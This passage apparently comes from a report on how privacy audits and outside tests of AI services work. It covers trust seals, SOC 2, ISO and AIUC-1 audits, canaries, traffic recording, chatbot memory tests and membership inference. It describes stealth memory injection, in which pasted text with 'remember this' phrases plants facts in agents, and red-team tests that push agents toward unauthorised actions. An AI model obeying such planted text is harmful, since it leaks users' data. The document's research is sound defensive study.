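*a*₁*q*₁ > *a*₂*q*₂,

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the shares of trustworthy and untrustworthy sites that apply, and *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the shares of those applicants that pass.

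In the earlier example, all 1,000 providers took the audit, and 200 of them mishandled data. Suppose instead that only 10% of the honest providers apply, compared with 30% of the mishandlers. As before, the auditors pass 95% of honest applicants and catch half of the mishandlers, so they certify 76 honest providers and 30 mishandlers. About 28% of certified providers then mishandle data, compared with 20% of the whole industry, so a user who picks a certified provider is more likely to get one that mishandles data than a user who picks at random from the whole industry.

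Better auditing can reverse this result. In the example, certified providers become less likely than uncertified ones to be mishandlers once auditors catch more than about 68% of the mishandlers that apply. If auditors catch 90%, about 7% of certified providers are mishandlers. Strict checks may also deter bad providers from applying, which would improve the certified group further.

Making the audit compulsory is another way to remove the selection. Both groups then "apply" at the same rate, as in the original example, and even a mediocre audit is informative. A compulsory scheme would also stop companies that expect a red light from avoiding the assessment. Pfeuffer's results suggest that they have a reason to avoid it, because people may treat an unlabelled product like one with a yellow light.

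Edelman presents BBBOnLine, a rival privacy seal, as a case where stricter checks worked. Applicants had to belong to a local branch of the Better Business Bureau, a US network that handles complaints about businesses, and have a satisfactory complaint record. Three of the 287 BBBOnLine sites in his data, or about 1%, were untrustworthy. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a result at least this good would occur about 7% of the time if BBBOnLine sites were no different from other sites. When Edelman looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, his estimate for the seal turned negative, though it was not statistically significant either.

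BBBOnLine, the stricter seal, also struggled to grow. It had issued only 631 privacy certificates and had a backlog of applications, and it later closed the programme to new applicants. Edelman thinks it closed because so few sites had chosen to take part. TRUSTe had more members, and both programmes charged the sites they certified.

If users had understood what TRUSTe's seal was worth, sites would have had no reason to keep paying for it. Edelman suggests that users learn slowly. TRUSTe's first members were reputable companies that gave the seal a good name, and later members could benefit from it. To test this, he applied SiteAdvisor's ratings to old membership lists. By this measure, none of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of its members in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. These figures cover all members, while the 5.4% covers only members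 among the popular sites. Because Edelman used recent ratings for every list, the increase came from TRUSTe admitting worse sites over time, not from existing members getting worse.

Some buyers responded to trust seals. Edelman cites research by Michael Baye and John Morgan on price-comparison sites, where merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers. This gives dishonest merchants a motive to get a seal.

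### Reactions to a description

The experiments on AI labels mostly measure how people react to being told about an audit. The hiring and loan systems that the Swiss participants rated existed only as descriptions, so nobody had audited them. Pfeuffer assigned the coloured lights at random, so a green light didn't indicate a better fridge. This design can show whether a label changes trust, but not whether it brings trust closer to the right level, since an imaginary product has no right level. The participants also had nothing to lose, unlike someone who pastes a medical record into a chatbot.

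Edelman's study, by contrast, used real certificates and evidence of how the sites behaved, but it did not measure how much visitors trusted the seals. Its data also come from mid-2000s websites. The same selection mechanism could operate among AI companies, but the TRUSTe figures cannot show how common it is there.

To find out whether audits help people trust the right services, researchers would need to measure both how much people trust each service and whether it deserves that trust. They could show users real audit reports, record which services the users chose, and compare those choices with how the services had handled data. This comparison would require more reliable evidence about data handling than the audits provide, for example from a court case or a leak.

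## What do auditors of AI services check in practice?

When business customers ask an AI company for evidence that it protects their data, the company usually offers a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate. For either one, auditors mostly examine how the company runs its service. They read access lists, change records and staff procedures, and they may never send the model a prompt. AIUC-1, a scheme launched in 2025, also tests how AI agents behave. These agents use a model to carry out tasks with tools such as email or a payment system.

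### A SOC 2 examination, step by step

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, writes the criteria, and licensed accountants from independent firms carry out the examinations.

The provider first writes a description of its system, covering its services, software, machines, people and data. This description sets the boundary of the audit. If a company describes its API and its business chatbot but not its free app, the auditor has no reason to look at the free app. The provider must disclose when it depends on subcontractors, but it can leave their controls out of the examination. For example, if it leaves out the controls of the company that decrypts prompts at the edge of the service, the auditor checks how the provider supervises that company but not what happens on its machines. The rules for these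 descriptions may soon change, since the AICPA is consulting on an update, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026).

The provider also chooses which categories of criteria to include. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) lists five: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the other four are optional. Confidentiality concerns information the provider has agreed to protect, such as a customer's source code, while privacy concerns personal information, including how the provider collects, uses, keeps and deletes it. A report limited to security can omit how long the provider keeps chats, even if the auditor found no problems.

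The criteria are broad, and each provider designs its own controls to meet them. A control is a procedure or technical safeguard. For example, one provider might conduct a quarterly review of who can open the conversation database, while another might meet the same criterion by granting access for only an hour at a time. The AICPA publishes "points of focus", which are suggestions for what a good control would address. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a provider's controls do not have to address every point. The provider and the auditor decide whether the controls materially meet the criteria.

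Auditors use the privacy criteria to check a provider against its own commitments. They check whether it keeps personal information only as long as its stated objectives require. A provider that promises to delete data after 30 days and one that promises to delete it after ten years can therefore both meet the criteria. Customers have to read the commitment itself to judge whether it is a good one.

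The auditor then tests the controls. In a type 1 examination, the auditor checks whether they were suitably designed and in place on a particular date. A type 2 examination also covers whether they worked over a period, typically several months, according to BriefGlance's *Voltaire's SOC 2 Audit Sets New Security Bar for AI in Insurance*. Suppose a manager must approve every request for access to the conversation database. For a type 1 report, the auditor might read the procedure and follow one request from start to finish. For a type 2 report, the auditor would get a list of all the requests from January to June, pick 25, and check that a manager approved each one before the access began. Auditors also interview staff, watch them work and sometimes repeat a control themselves. Because an employee's word is weak evidence, they normally back up an interview with a record.

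Finally, the auditor gives an opinion. Suppose 2 of the 25 requests had no approval. The auditor lists both as exceptions in the report. If a monthly review of access caught them within days, the auditor may still conclude that the provider met the criterion and give a clean opinion. If nothing else caught them, the auditor may give a qualified opinion, which names the criterion that the provider failed to meet. A provider with a qualified opinion can still truthfully advertise that it has a SOC 2 report, so customers need to read the opinion and the exceptions. Providers usually share these only under a confidentiality agreement.

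Sensiba's *AI Accuracy* points out that SOC reports focus on IT controls and do not validate a model's logic or check it for bias. The gap is real, though Sensiba, an audit firm, has an interest in it because it sells a separate examination of model performance. In October 2026 the AICPA proposed criteria that would narrow the gap. Umesh reports that the draft's added points of focus include AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (corrupting a model through its training data) and the management of training data. The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027. If approved, the new criteria would apply to examinations that start on or after 31 December 2027, although providers could adopt them earlier.

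The proposal includes these AI topics only as points of focus. If the AICPA keeps the rule that Baker Tilly describes, an auditor could still give a clean opinion to a provider with no specific control over its training data, as long as both agreed that other controls met the criterion.

### ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001

A SOC 2 examination produces an accountant's report, while an audit against ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for information security, produces a certificate from an accredited certification body (Control Institute, *Assurance Engagement*). Customers can learn more from a type 2 SOC 2 report, which lists the tests and their results, than from a certificate, which states little more than the standard, the scope and the dates.

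An ISO auditor examines a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and regular reviews through which an organisation handles a type of risk. Under ISO/IEC 27001, a company lists its security risks, decides what to do about each one, and compares its choices with the standard's catalogue of 93 controls. It may leave out a control if it can justify the omission. One control is to delete information the company no longer needs, so an auditor may well ask about deletion. But the standard sets no time limit for deletion, and its coverage of personal data is mainly about security. Companies that want a certificate for privacy management can use a separate standard, ISO/IEC 27701.

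ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to AI. A company has to assess how its AI systems could affect people, assign responsibility for the systems, manage the data that goes into them and monitor them in use. According to Sensiba, ANAB, a US body that approves certifiers, granted its first accreditation for the standard only in September 2024. The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard covers the management system, not the behaviour of the AI. A company whose chatbot often gives wrong answers could still earn the certificate if it had assessed that risk and followed its own procedure for dealing with errors.

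### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents, created AIUC-1. Zeltser counts more than 50 controls in AIUC-1, grouped under safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. AIUC runs the technical tests itself and repeats them every quarter between the annual audits. An audit firm collects the other evidence and writes the report. One such firm is BSI, the British standards body, whose *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes its part as an audit of policies, processes and operational controls.

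AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, written for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, considers a hypothetical agent that might make an unauthorised refund or use the wrong payment tool. The evidence would include settings that restrict which tools the agent can use, limits on its transactions and a record of every tool it has used. The company might also require a person to approve sensitive actions. A tester then tries to get the agent to take unauthorised actions, read restricted data and make decisions outside its task. The report records what the tester found, how the company fixed it, and whether the fix passed a second test.

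AIUC argues that testing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether an agent is properly controlled, because the same model could be harmless in one company's system and able to move money in another's. It also recommends that auditors rely on records of what an agent did, such as the tools it used and the approvals it received. A model's written account of its reasoning may not match the steps it took, so an auditor who relied on it could be falsely reassured.

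AIUC-1 covers privacy more directly than a SOC 2 report limited to security. AIUC-1's *Data & Privacy* lists requirements to set a policy on the use and retention of customer data, limit what the agent collects, keep customers' data separate and prevent leaks of personal information. But the quarterly retests may add little on retention. *Establish input data policy*, an entry in myctrl.tools' online catalogue of controls, lists the frequency of the policy requirement as every 12 months.

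Another weakness Zeltser finds is that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the company decides which agent to certify and which tools and data flows to include. Documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society requirements. Since the certificate reflects only the annual audit, Zeltser advises buyers to also ask for the latest quarterly results.

KPMG holds an AIUC-1 certificate and says other holders include Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable. A certificate's scope can be narrow. CFO Dive reports that KPMG's covers aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews KPMG's own staff by voice to collect their expertise. Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG called the certification "evidence of rigor" but added that it does not eliminate risk.

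In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced that they would combine their schemes (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes the offering as a SOC 2 examination paired with AIUC-1 certification, including quarterly retests, and calls it a promising step. Her firm, Schellman, stands to gain because it was the first accredited AIUC-1 auditor. The scheme is still in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027. The two halves fit together well because accountants have long experience of checking whether a company followed its procedures over six months, and AIUC's testers can check whether an agent resists an attack. A customer who cares about data retention should still ask whether the SOC 2 half includes the privacy category.

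| Scheme | What the auditor examines | What the customer gets | Privacy | Model behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | The provider's own controls, on a date or over a period | An accountant's opinion, with test results if it is type 2 | Only if the provider adds that category | No |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | How the company manages information security | A certificate | Mainly as a matter of security | No |
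| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the company manages its AI systems | A certificate | Partly, through rules for the data used in AI | Only the company's procedures for managing it |
| AIUC-1 | A chosen agent and the controls around it | A certificate and a report | Yes, mainly through documents and settings | Yes, with quarterly retests |

### Which services the audits cover

*Can You Trust Your Copilot?* (AL-Maamari, 2025) compared the mid-2025 privacy documents of five AI coding assistants: OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, GitHub Copilot and Amazon Q Developer. All five providers had third-party audits for their enterprise services, but SOC 2 reports were often unavailable for the consumer versions. Someone who asks a chatbot about a blood test through a personal account may therefore be using a service with no available audit report, even if their employer's account has one.

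Having an audit also did little to distinguish the more private services from the rest. AL-Maamari scored each assistant on 14 criteria, with weights set by a legal expert and a data protection officer. The totals ranged from 68 out of 100 for OpenAI to 89 for Google, and both had audits. The scores are based on what the providers wrote about their practices, not on tests of their systems. Still, services with very different terms can all have audits, which is expected if the audits mostly check providers against their own commitments.

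Certificates expire and their scope changes, so a list from 2025 is only a starting point. ISO certificates normally last three years, with a check every year. For example, the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that Anthropic announced in January 2025 should still be valid in December 2026 if the company has passed its yearly checks. Customers should ask their provider for the current certificate and check that it names the product they use.

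### Testing a promise to delete chats

Under AIUC-1, an auditor could accept fairly thin evidence that a provider keeps a promise to remove chats from its systems within 30 days after users delete them. According to myctrl.tools, companies typically use their terms of service or privacy policy to show that they have a policy, and a screenshot to show that they have put it into effect. The screenshot might show a scheduled deletion program, a storage rule that removes old files, or a log of past deletions. A screenshot of a storage rule doesn't show that the rule was on all year or that it covered every copy.

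An auditor who wanted to test the promise thoroughly would combine several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | How the auditor uses it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy policy and contracts | To establish when the 30 days start and which data are exempt | Whether anyone follows them |
| Data flow diagram and inventory of data stores | To find every place where a chat or a copy of it could end up | Stores that nobody recorded |
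| Deletion settings and code | To check that the rules cover chats and use the right period | Whether the deletion program ran |
| Change records | To see whether anyone altered or paused the rules during the year | Changes made outside the normal process |
| Deletion logs | To look for failed or missing runs | Data that the program was never set up to delete |
| A sample of deleted chats | To search databases and backups for the text | Copies in places the auditor did not search |
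| Interviews with engineers and support staff | To ask who can pause deletion, and where people copy chats when they investigate a fault | Practices that the staff do not know about or do not mention |

Some failures appear only when the auditor considers several settings together. Suppose the main database deletes chats on day 30, as promised, and the company keeps each nightly backup for 35 days. The last backup made before the deletion still contains the chat, so the text survives until about day 65. An auditor would find this breach by following a single chat through the system, even though each setting complies with its own policy.

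The change records matter because a setting that looks correct on the day of the visit may have been different earlier. If an engineer raised the period from 30 days to 90 in April to investigate a fault and changed it back in June, an auditor who looked at the setting in July would see 30. The change records would show the two months at 90, provided the engineer used the normal process.

Auditors also have to decide how to treat exceptions. During the New York Times lawsuit, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted. AL-Maamari concludes that this contradicted what OpenAI had told users about deletion and made its process for deletion requests "functionally misleading". An auditor who judged the promise as written could reasonably disagree, because OpenAI's terms exempt data that it must keep for legal reasons. Users who expected deleted chats to disappear would probably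 care more about AL-Maamari's point.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*, which cover companies that build applications on AI models, tell auditors to look for existing ISO 27001 or SOC 2 documents. Relying on earlier audits can save time, but the new auditor may repeat the earlier auditors' mistakes.

### How much can a sample find?

Auditors usually check a sample instead of everything, so they can miss a violation even when they do everything correctly. Suppose a provider has 200 data stores, and one of them retains prompts in violation of the company's policy. If the auditor picks 25 stores at random, the chance that the sample includes that store is 25/200, or 12.5%.

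If five of the 200 stores keep prompts, the chance of seeing at least one is

1 − (175/200 × 174/199 × 173/198 × 172/197 × 171/196) ≈ 49%.

The sample leaves out 175 stores, so the first fraction is the chance that one particular bad store is among them. Each later fraction is the chance that the next bad store was also left out, given that the earlier ones were. Even with five bad stores, the auditor is slightly more likely than not to miss them all. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the auditor would need to check 90 stores, or 190 if only one store is bad.

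A sample of 25 works much better for failures that happen often. If managers forget to approve 10% of access requests, a random sample of 25 will include at least one missing approval about 93% of the time. Sampling suits the questions that accountants traditionally ask, such as whether staff usually follow a procedure, but it is a poor way to find one forgotten database, which might hold millions of conversations.

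Repeating the audit helps only if the auditor draws a new sample. Over five annual audits with fresh random samples, the chance of seeing the single bad store at least once rises from 12.5% to about 49%. If the auditor returns to the same 25 stores every year, the chance stays at 12.5%.

An auditor can improve on a random sample. If the data flow diagram shows that only 20 of the 200 stores receive prompts, the auditor can check all 20. A short program could also collect the retention settings from all 200 stores in less time than a person would need to inspect 25. The auditor would still have to sample the stores' contents, because they may not match the settings.

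All of these figures assume that the bad store is in the inventory. If it isn't, sampling cannot find it, even if the auditor checks every store listed. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* presents accurate data flow diagrams and a full hardware inventory as requirements, following the AICPA's 2022 revision of its points of focus. Under Baker Tilly's looser reading, controls need not address every point of focus. Even a complete hardware inventory might not include a cloud storage account that an engineer rented for a weekend project and forgot to close.

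To check that an inventory is complete, the auditor needs to compare it with a record that somebody else made for another purpose. The cloud company's bill is a good candidate, because the company has an incentive to charge for every account. If the bill lists 203 storage accounts and the inventory lists 200, the auditor can ask what the other three contain.

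## What can outsiders learn by testing a service?

Outside researchers can test a service by opening an account and entering made-up information. They can then record what leaves their own devices, question the service later, and check whether other companies, such as advertisers, seem to have learned it. Researchers have audited chatbots, browser extensions and smart speakers this way without the companies' help. However, they don't have access to a provider's internal records, such as its cloud bills or deletion logs.

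### Canaries

A canary is a unique made-up item whose later appearance shows where data went. The SiteAdvisor testers used canaries when they gave each website a different email address. Any message to one of these addresses had to come from the site that was given it or from someone who got the address through that site.

The harder a canary is to guess, the better evidence it provides. Suppose a researcher gives a chatbot a random nine-digit number as her customer number, deletes the conversation, and asks for the number a month later. A service that kept nothing would have a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing it, so a correct answer almost proves that the service stored it. If she had said only that she was born in the 1980s, a correct answer would prove much less.

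A canary that never reappears is weak evidence that the service deleted it. In the earlier example, 20% of the industry's providers mishandle data. Suppose a mishandler keeps the number it should have deleted but has only a 5% chance of revealing it, because the chatbot rarely searches the database that holds the copy. If the number does not reappear, then by Bayes' rule the chance that this provider is a mishandler falls only from 20% to about 19%.

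Repeating the test may not help, because every test will fail if the chatbot has no connection to that database. Canaries in a model's training data need different tests, since a model can learn from a text without being able to repeat it.

### Recording network traffic

Researchers who control a browser can read its encrypted traffic with a proxy, a program placed between the browser and the internet. They set the browser to trust the proxy, which decrypts each message, records it, encrypts it again and sends it on.

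In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) used a proxy to audit ten AI browser assistants (nine in the later conference version), which are extensions that summarise web pages and answer questions about them. Some have "ChatGPT" or "Copilot" in their names, but Claburn, reporting on the study for The Register, notes that their makers have no affiliation with OpenAI or Microsoft.

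The researchers opened 20 websites with each assistant, for a total of 200 experiments. Half of the sites were private, such as a university health portal, and the researchers logged in to these with their own accounts. On each site, they asked the assistant to summarise the page and then answer a question about it.

Several assistants sent medical records to their makers' servers. An assistant called Merlin also sent what the user had typed into forms, including a Social Security number on the US tax authority's website, and passed users' questions to Google Analytics. Two others, Harpa and MaxAI, sent the addresses of visited pages to Mixpanel, an analytics company. Perplexity's assistant sent its server only the address of the page to be summarised. The server then fetched the page itself, but it had no login, so it could not read private pages.

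A recording like this is direct evidence that data left the computer, but to decide whether a company broke a promise, researchers also have to read what it promised. Harpa's page in the Chrome extension store said "we do not collect or sell userdata", which is hard to reconcile with sending whole web pages to its servers. Sider sent user identifiers to Google Analytics, but its privacy policy gave some warning. *AI browsers share sensitive personal data, new study finds* (Desmarais, 2025) reports that the policy allows Sider to share personal information with companies that help run the service.

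According to Claburn's paraphrase, Harpa replied that the extension sends data to the cloud by default and that users who dislike this can run a model on their own computer. The reply confirms the transfer but doesn't explain the statement in the store.

The websites of chatbots can leak conversations too. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) tested 42 of these sites in May 2026. In one test, they asked general-purpose chatbots to recommend a dentist in a particular neighbourhood. Many chatbots summarise such a question in the title of the web page. Tracking scripts from advertising and analytics companies routinely read page titles, which on a chatbot's site can reveal what the user asked.

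Bekos and colleagues found that 21 of the 42 sites sent conversation titles to outside trackers and nine sent the user's exact words. Eleven of the 13 general-purpose chatbots that leaked such content also sent trackers the user's email address, which lets the tracker connect the question to a person. The researchers believe the tracking scripts pick up conversations inadvertently, since the scripts work the same way on ordinary websites.

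How much a recording catches depends on what the researchers do while it runs. *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan and Vekaria, 2026), an earlier audit, found that 17 of 20 chatbots shared some information with at least one outside company. Three sent readable text from prompts and replies to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that lets website owners replay a visitor's session. But Bekos and colleagues point out that the audit used only one prompt per chatbot, so it could miss titles that a script reads only when the user continues or switches conversations.

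Traffic recorded on a user's computer also does not show where the provider's servers send data. If a chatbot company forwarded the conversation about the blood test from its own servers to a contractor, the recording would not show the transfer because the data would not pass through the user's computer.

### Comparing accounts

Researchers may be unable to decrypt a smart speaker's traffic. In *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*, Iqbal, Bahrami and colleagues (2022) could see which servers Amazon's Echo speakers contacted but not what data the speakers sent. They therefore looked for the data's effects elsewhere, by comparing accounts that received a treatment with a control.

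The researchers set up ten personas, each with its own speaker, Amazon account and internet address. They gave nine of the personas an interest each, such as fashion or pets, then installed 50 popular voice apps on that subject and spoke commands to the apps. The tenth was the control, with no apps and no commands. They then visited the same websites from browsers logged in to each account and recorded how much advertisers bid to show an ad. They kept other conditions as similar as they could, so higher bids for one of the nine accounts than for the control would suggest that activity on the speaker had influenced the advertising.

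Installing the apps made no clear difference to the bids. After the researchers also used the apps, six of the nine treated accounts attracted significantly higher bids than the control. The median bid for the pets account was about five times the control's.

The figure highlighted in the study's abstract, bids up to 30 times higher, is weaker evidence. It compares the highest bids for the health and fitness account with the control's average, and that account was one of the three whose bids did not differ significantly from the control's overall.

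It is also unclear how the information reached the advertisers. Iqbal and colleagues found that 41 advertisers matched their browser identifiers with Amazon's, a practice called cookie syncing, and that these advertisers synced with 247 other companies. Syncing lets companies combine what they know about a person, but it doesn't show that they exchanged data from the speakers. Advertisers that synced with Amazon bid more than other advertisers for most of the treated accounts. But they also bid about three times as much as the others, on average, for the control account, which had no voice app activity to share.

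Amazon's own records provided more direct evidence. The researchers asked the company for the data it held on each persona's account, as any customer can. For the fashion persona, Amazon had inferred an interest in "Fashion" and "Beauty & Personal Care". It returned inferred interests for only three of the personas, so an empty reply would not have ruled out that Amazon had inferred some.

In a statement quoted in Tom's Guide's *Amazon Echo voice data used for ad targeting, researchers say*, Amazon called many of the study's conclusions "inaccurate inferences or speculation" and said that it did not share requests made to Alexa, the speaker's voice assistant, with advertising networks. But it acknowledged that a purchase or a song requested through Alexa may inform the ads a customer sees.

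Both sides could be right about the main facts, because Amazon could use the interests it infers to place ads on other websites without sharing the requests. Iqbal and colleagues also concluded that Amazon had a crucial role in the targeting, and perhaps the only one. Amazon's policies had not clearly disclosed this use of the data. After the researchers released their findings, the company added a disclosure to two of its Alexa help pages.

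### Planting memories in five AI agents

Researchers can also test what a chatbot with long-term memory stores by planting a fact and checking whether the service repeats it in a later conversation. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested the memory of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika in about 3,800 sessions during June and July 2026.

The researchers invented two personas and gave each one values for 83 personal attributes, ranging from names and credit card numbers to illnesses, debts and drug use. As with canaries, they chose unusual values and combinations, such as a young adult with a rare chronic illness. They also used GPT-2, an older language model, to check that the values were hard to predict.

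A program then typed the personas' messages into the agents' websites. There were two ways of planting the facts:

- In the ordinary conversations, the persona mentioned the facts while asking for help with a task such as writing an email or planning a budget. The persona never asked the agent to remember anything.
- In the pasted-text conversations, the persona pasted in an email or document that contained both the facts and phrases like "remember this". The persona then asked for something else, such as a summary. The researchers call this technique stealth memory injection.

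The researchers questioned the agents under three memory settings. In the first, the agents kept everything. In the second, the researchers deleted the chats but not the agents' saved memories. In the third, they deleted both.

To find out what an agent had stored, the researchers first looked at the list of memories it shows the user. Next they asked it, "What do you remember about me?" Finally, they took each attribute in turn and asked whether the agent remembered it and, if so, exactly what it was. The table shows how many of the 83 attributes each method found after ordinary conversations, with the chats deleted and the saved memories kept. The counts are calculated from the study's percentages, and Replika's total is calculated from the average for all five agents.

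| Agent | Displayed to the user | General question | Specific questions | Found by any method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 | 26 | 59 | 67 |
| Gemini | 0 | 14 | 25 | 28 |
| Copilot | 0 | 15 | 29 | 33 |
| Claude | 21 | 5 | 21 | 26 |
| Replika | 32 | 35 | 40 | 49 |

In Jarin and colleagues' detailed results, specific questions recovered 42% of the 83 attributes on average and the displayed memory listed 21%, a gap of 21.2 percentage points. They summarise the gap between displayed and stored memory as about 20%, saying in one place that displayed memory reveals 20% less than the total stored and in another that specific questions recover 20% more than the display. The display listed only about half as many attributes as the specific questions recovered, which is a much larger gap than "20% less" suggests.

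Results also varied widely between agents. Gemini and Copilot displayed nothing, while Claude displayed as many attributes as the specific questions recovered. But the three methods together found five attributes that Claude did not display. After the pasted-text conversations, the average gap grew to 25.5 points.

The phrases in the pasted text made most agents store more attributes. Copilot's total rose from 33 to 54 and Claude's from 26 to 39, but Replika's fell from 49 to 39. A user who pastes in a colleague's email could therefore add to an agent's memory without meaning to.

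An agent's denial that it had a piece of information was poor evidence that it lacked it. The researchers also tried indirect prompts, such as an urgent half-finished sentence or a task that required the missing fact. In one case, Copilot denied having the persona's date of birth when asked directly, then gave it in response to an indirect prompt. An auditor who had asked only the direct question would have recorded that Copilot did not have it.

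In another test, the researchers connected Gemini to an email account and counted the planted facts that appeared in messages to an outside recipient, excluding any mentioned in the current conversation. Gemini disclosed 59 of the 83 facts at least once, including a home address and an immigration status. The prompts were designed to cause leaks, so this proof of concept shows that Gemini can leak remembered facts by email, but not how often it would do so in normal use.

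### Memories that survived deletion

For the third setting, the researchers deleted the chats and the saved memories, waited 48 hours and asked again. Gemini's option to delete all memories was missing, so they followed Google's alternative instructions. The table gives the percentage of answers to specific questions that revealed the planted fact. "Before" means only the chats were deleted, and "after" means the saved memories were too. The last column averages the results after deletion across both kinds of conversation and across direct and indirect prompts. Replika's "before" figures were again calculated from the averages.

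| Agent | Ordinary conversations, before | Ordinary conversations, after | Pasted text, before | Pasted text, after | Average after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% | 28.3% | 17.8% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% | about 21% | 17.8% | 15.4% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 1.9% | 10.4% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 7.9% | 3.7% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 2.1% |

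Some of these answers are strong evidence that data survived. After deletion, ChatGPT still revealed that a persona had ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, and had been approved for an H-1B work visa. ChatGPT is very unlikely to have guessed both.

Other attributes are much easier to guess. An agent that picks one of two genders at random will be right half the time. If it makes three independent guesses, it will be right at least once 87.5% of the time. A service can also estimate a user's country from their internet address. This matters because location was among the facts most often revealed after deletion.

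The browser-assistant audit shows that an assistant's guess about a user can look like something it remembered. Vekaria and colleagues told the assistants about a rich man from southern California, born in 1989, who liked horse riding. They then asked yes-or-no questions such as "Do I like Equestrian Sports?" In control runs, they asked the same questions without telling the assistants anything first. Two assistants, Sider and Monica, still said yes to the questions about horse riding and being born in the 1980s, so a yes to those questions could not show that they had remembered what they were told.

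The Copilot extension, which is not Microsoft's agent, gave more convincing results. It answered no to all five questions in the control runs, but yes to all five after the researchers included the facts in searches, even in a new browser tab.

Jarin and colleagues asked for the exact value of each attribute, which hints at the answer less than a yes-or-no question does. But they report no control accounts, which are fresh accounts that receive the same questions without the planted facts. The share of correct answers from these accounts would show how much of the apparent leakage was guessing. Without that comparison, the evidence is strongest for rare facts like the visa and weakest for common ones like gender.

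Errors could also come from the language model, GPT-4.1, that was used to judge whether each answer revealed a planted fact. Its judgments matched those of human reviewers on 99% of a sample of 500 answers, which is accurate enough to establish that ChatGPT leaked. But a 1% error rate could account for all of the 0.6% leakage that the study reports for Claude after ordinary conversations. The finding that every agent leaked after deletion therefore depends, for Claude, mostly on the 5% leakage in the pasted-text conversations.

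The study's many answers also came from only two personas, so they are not independent. If deletion failed for one account, dozens of its answers could leak. This might explain why deletion made almost no difference to Copilot after ordinary conversations but removed nearly all the leakage after pasted text. Testing more personas would show whether Copilot treats the two kinds of memory differently or whether something went wrong in one set of tests.

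The personas were not typical users either. Someone who mentions 83 personal facts in a few weeks may trigger memory features more than most people do. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead analysed 2,050 memory entries from 80 real ChatGPT users. Jarin and colleagues report that 96% of those entries were created without the user asking, and 28% contained personal information. This supports the finding that ChatGPT stores facts unprompted. But real users' data is harder to use for testing deletion, because researchers don't know everything that each person has told the service.

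Outsiders can also test only the services they can access. The FORGETMENOT audit used free accounts and had to leave out Grok, whose defences against automated users blocked the researchers' program. Such defences could also help a provider spot an auditor's accounts.

Jarin and colleagues report no replies from the five companies, but OpenAI and Anthropic could answer that they allow up to 30 days to remove deleted chats from their systems, and the researchers waited only two. If an agent repeats a deleted fact on the second day, deletion has not yet taken full effect. Most users would probably not expect that, but it doesn't necessarily mean the company broke its written promise.

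Asking again after 30 days would be a fairer test of that promise. If ChatGPT still mentioned the visa, OpenAI would have to cite one of its exceptions or admit a breach. If ChatGPT no longer mentioned it, OpenAI might have erased the fact, or might only have cut off ChatGPT's access to a copy the company still held.

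## Can tests show whose data a model was trained on?

Asking a chatbot for a planted fact can't settle whether the company trained on it, so researchers use a more sensitive method called membership inference. It guesses from a model's behaviour whether a particular record was in the training data. An auditor can use it to check a promise such as "we do not train on your chats". It can also expose errors in differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much a model can reveal about any one person.

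Membership inference works best when the auditor can take part in the training. With a finished commercial model, the evidence is usually too weak to support an accusation that it was trained on a particular person's text, unless somebody planted random text in the data beforehand.

### How a score becomes a test

Training improves a model's outputs on the training data, so the model tends to do better on those records than on similar ones it wasn't trained on. A language model processes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If a hospital letter was in the training data, the model will tend to assign slightly higher probabilities to the words that come next in that letter than if it had not been trained on the letter.

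In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained a second model to recognise such differences. They showed that models built with commercial services from Google and Amazon could be vulnerable to this attack. One of their datasets contained hospital discharge records, where being in the data reveals that someone was a patient.

The simplest test averages the model's log-probabilities over a text and flags it as training data if the result exceeds a threshold. But some texts are easy to predict whether or not the model was trained on them, so a standard legal disclaimer will score higher than most poems. Stronger tests therefore compare the model with reference models, which are similar models whose training data the tester knows. If the model gives a text a much higher probability than reference models trained without it do,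 that is better evidence than if all the models give it a high probability.

Such a test has a true positive rate (TPR), the share of members it flags, and a false positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with the AUC, which is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

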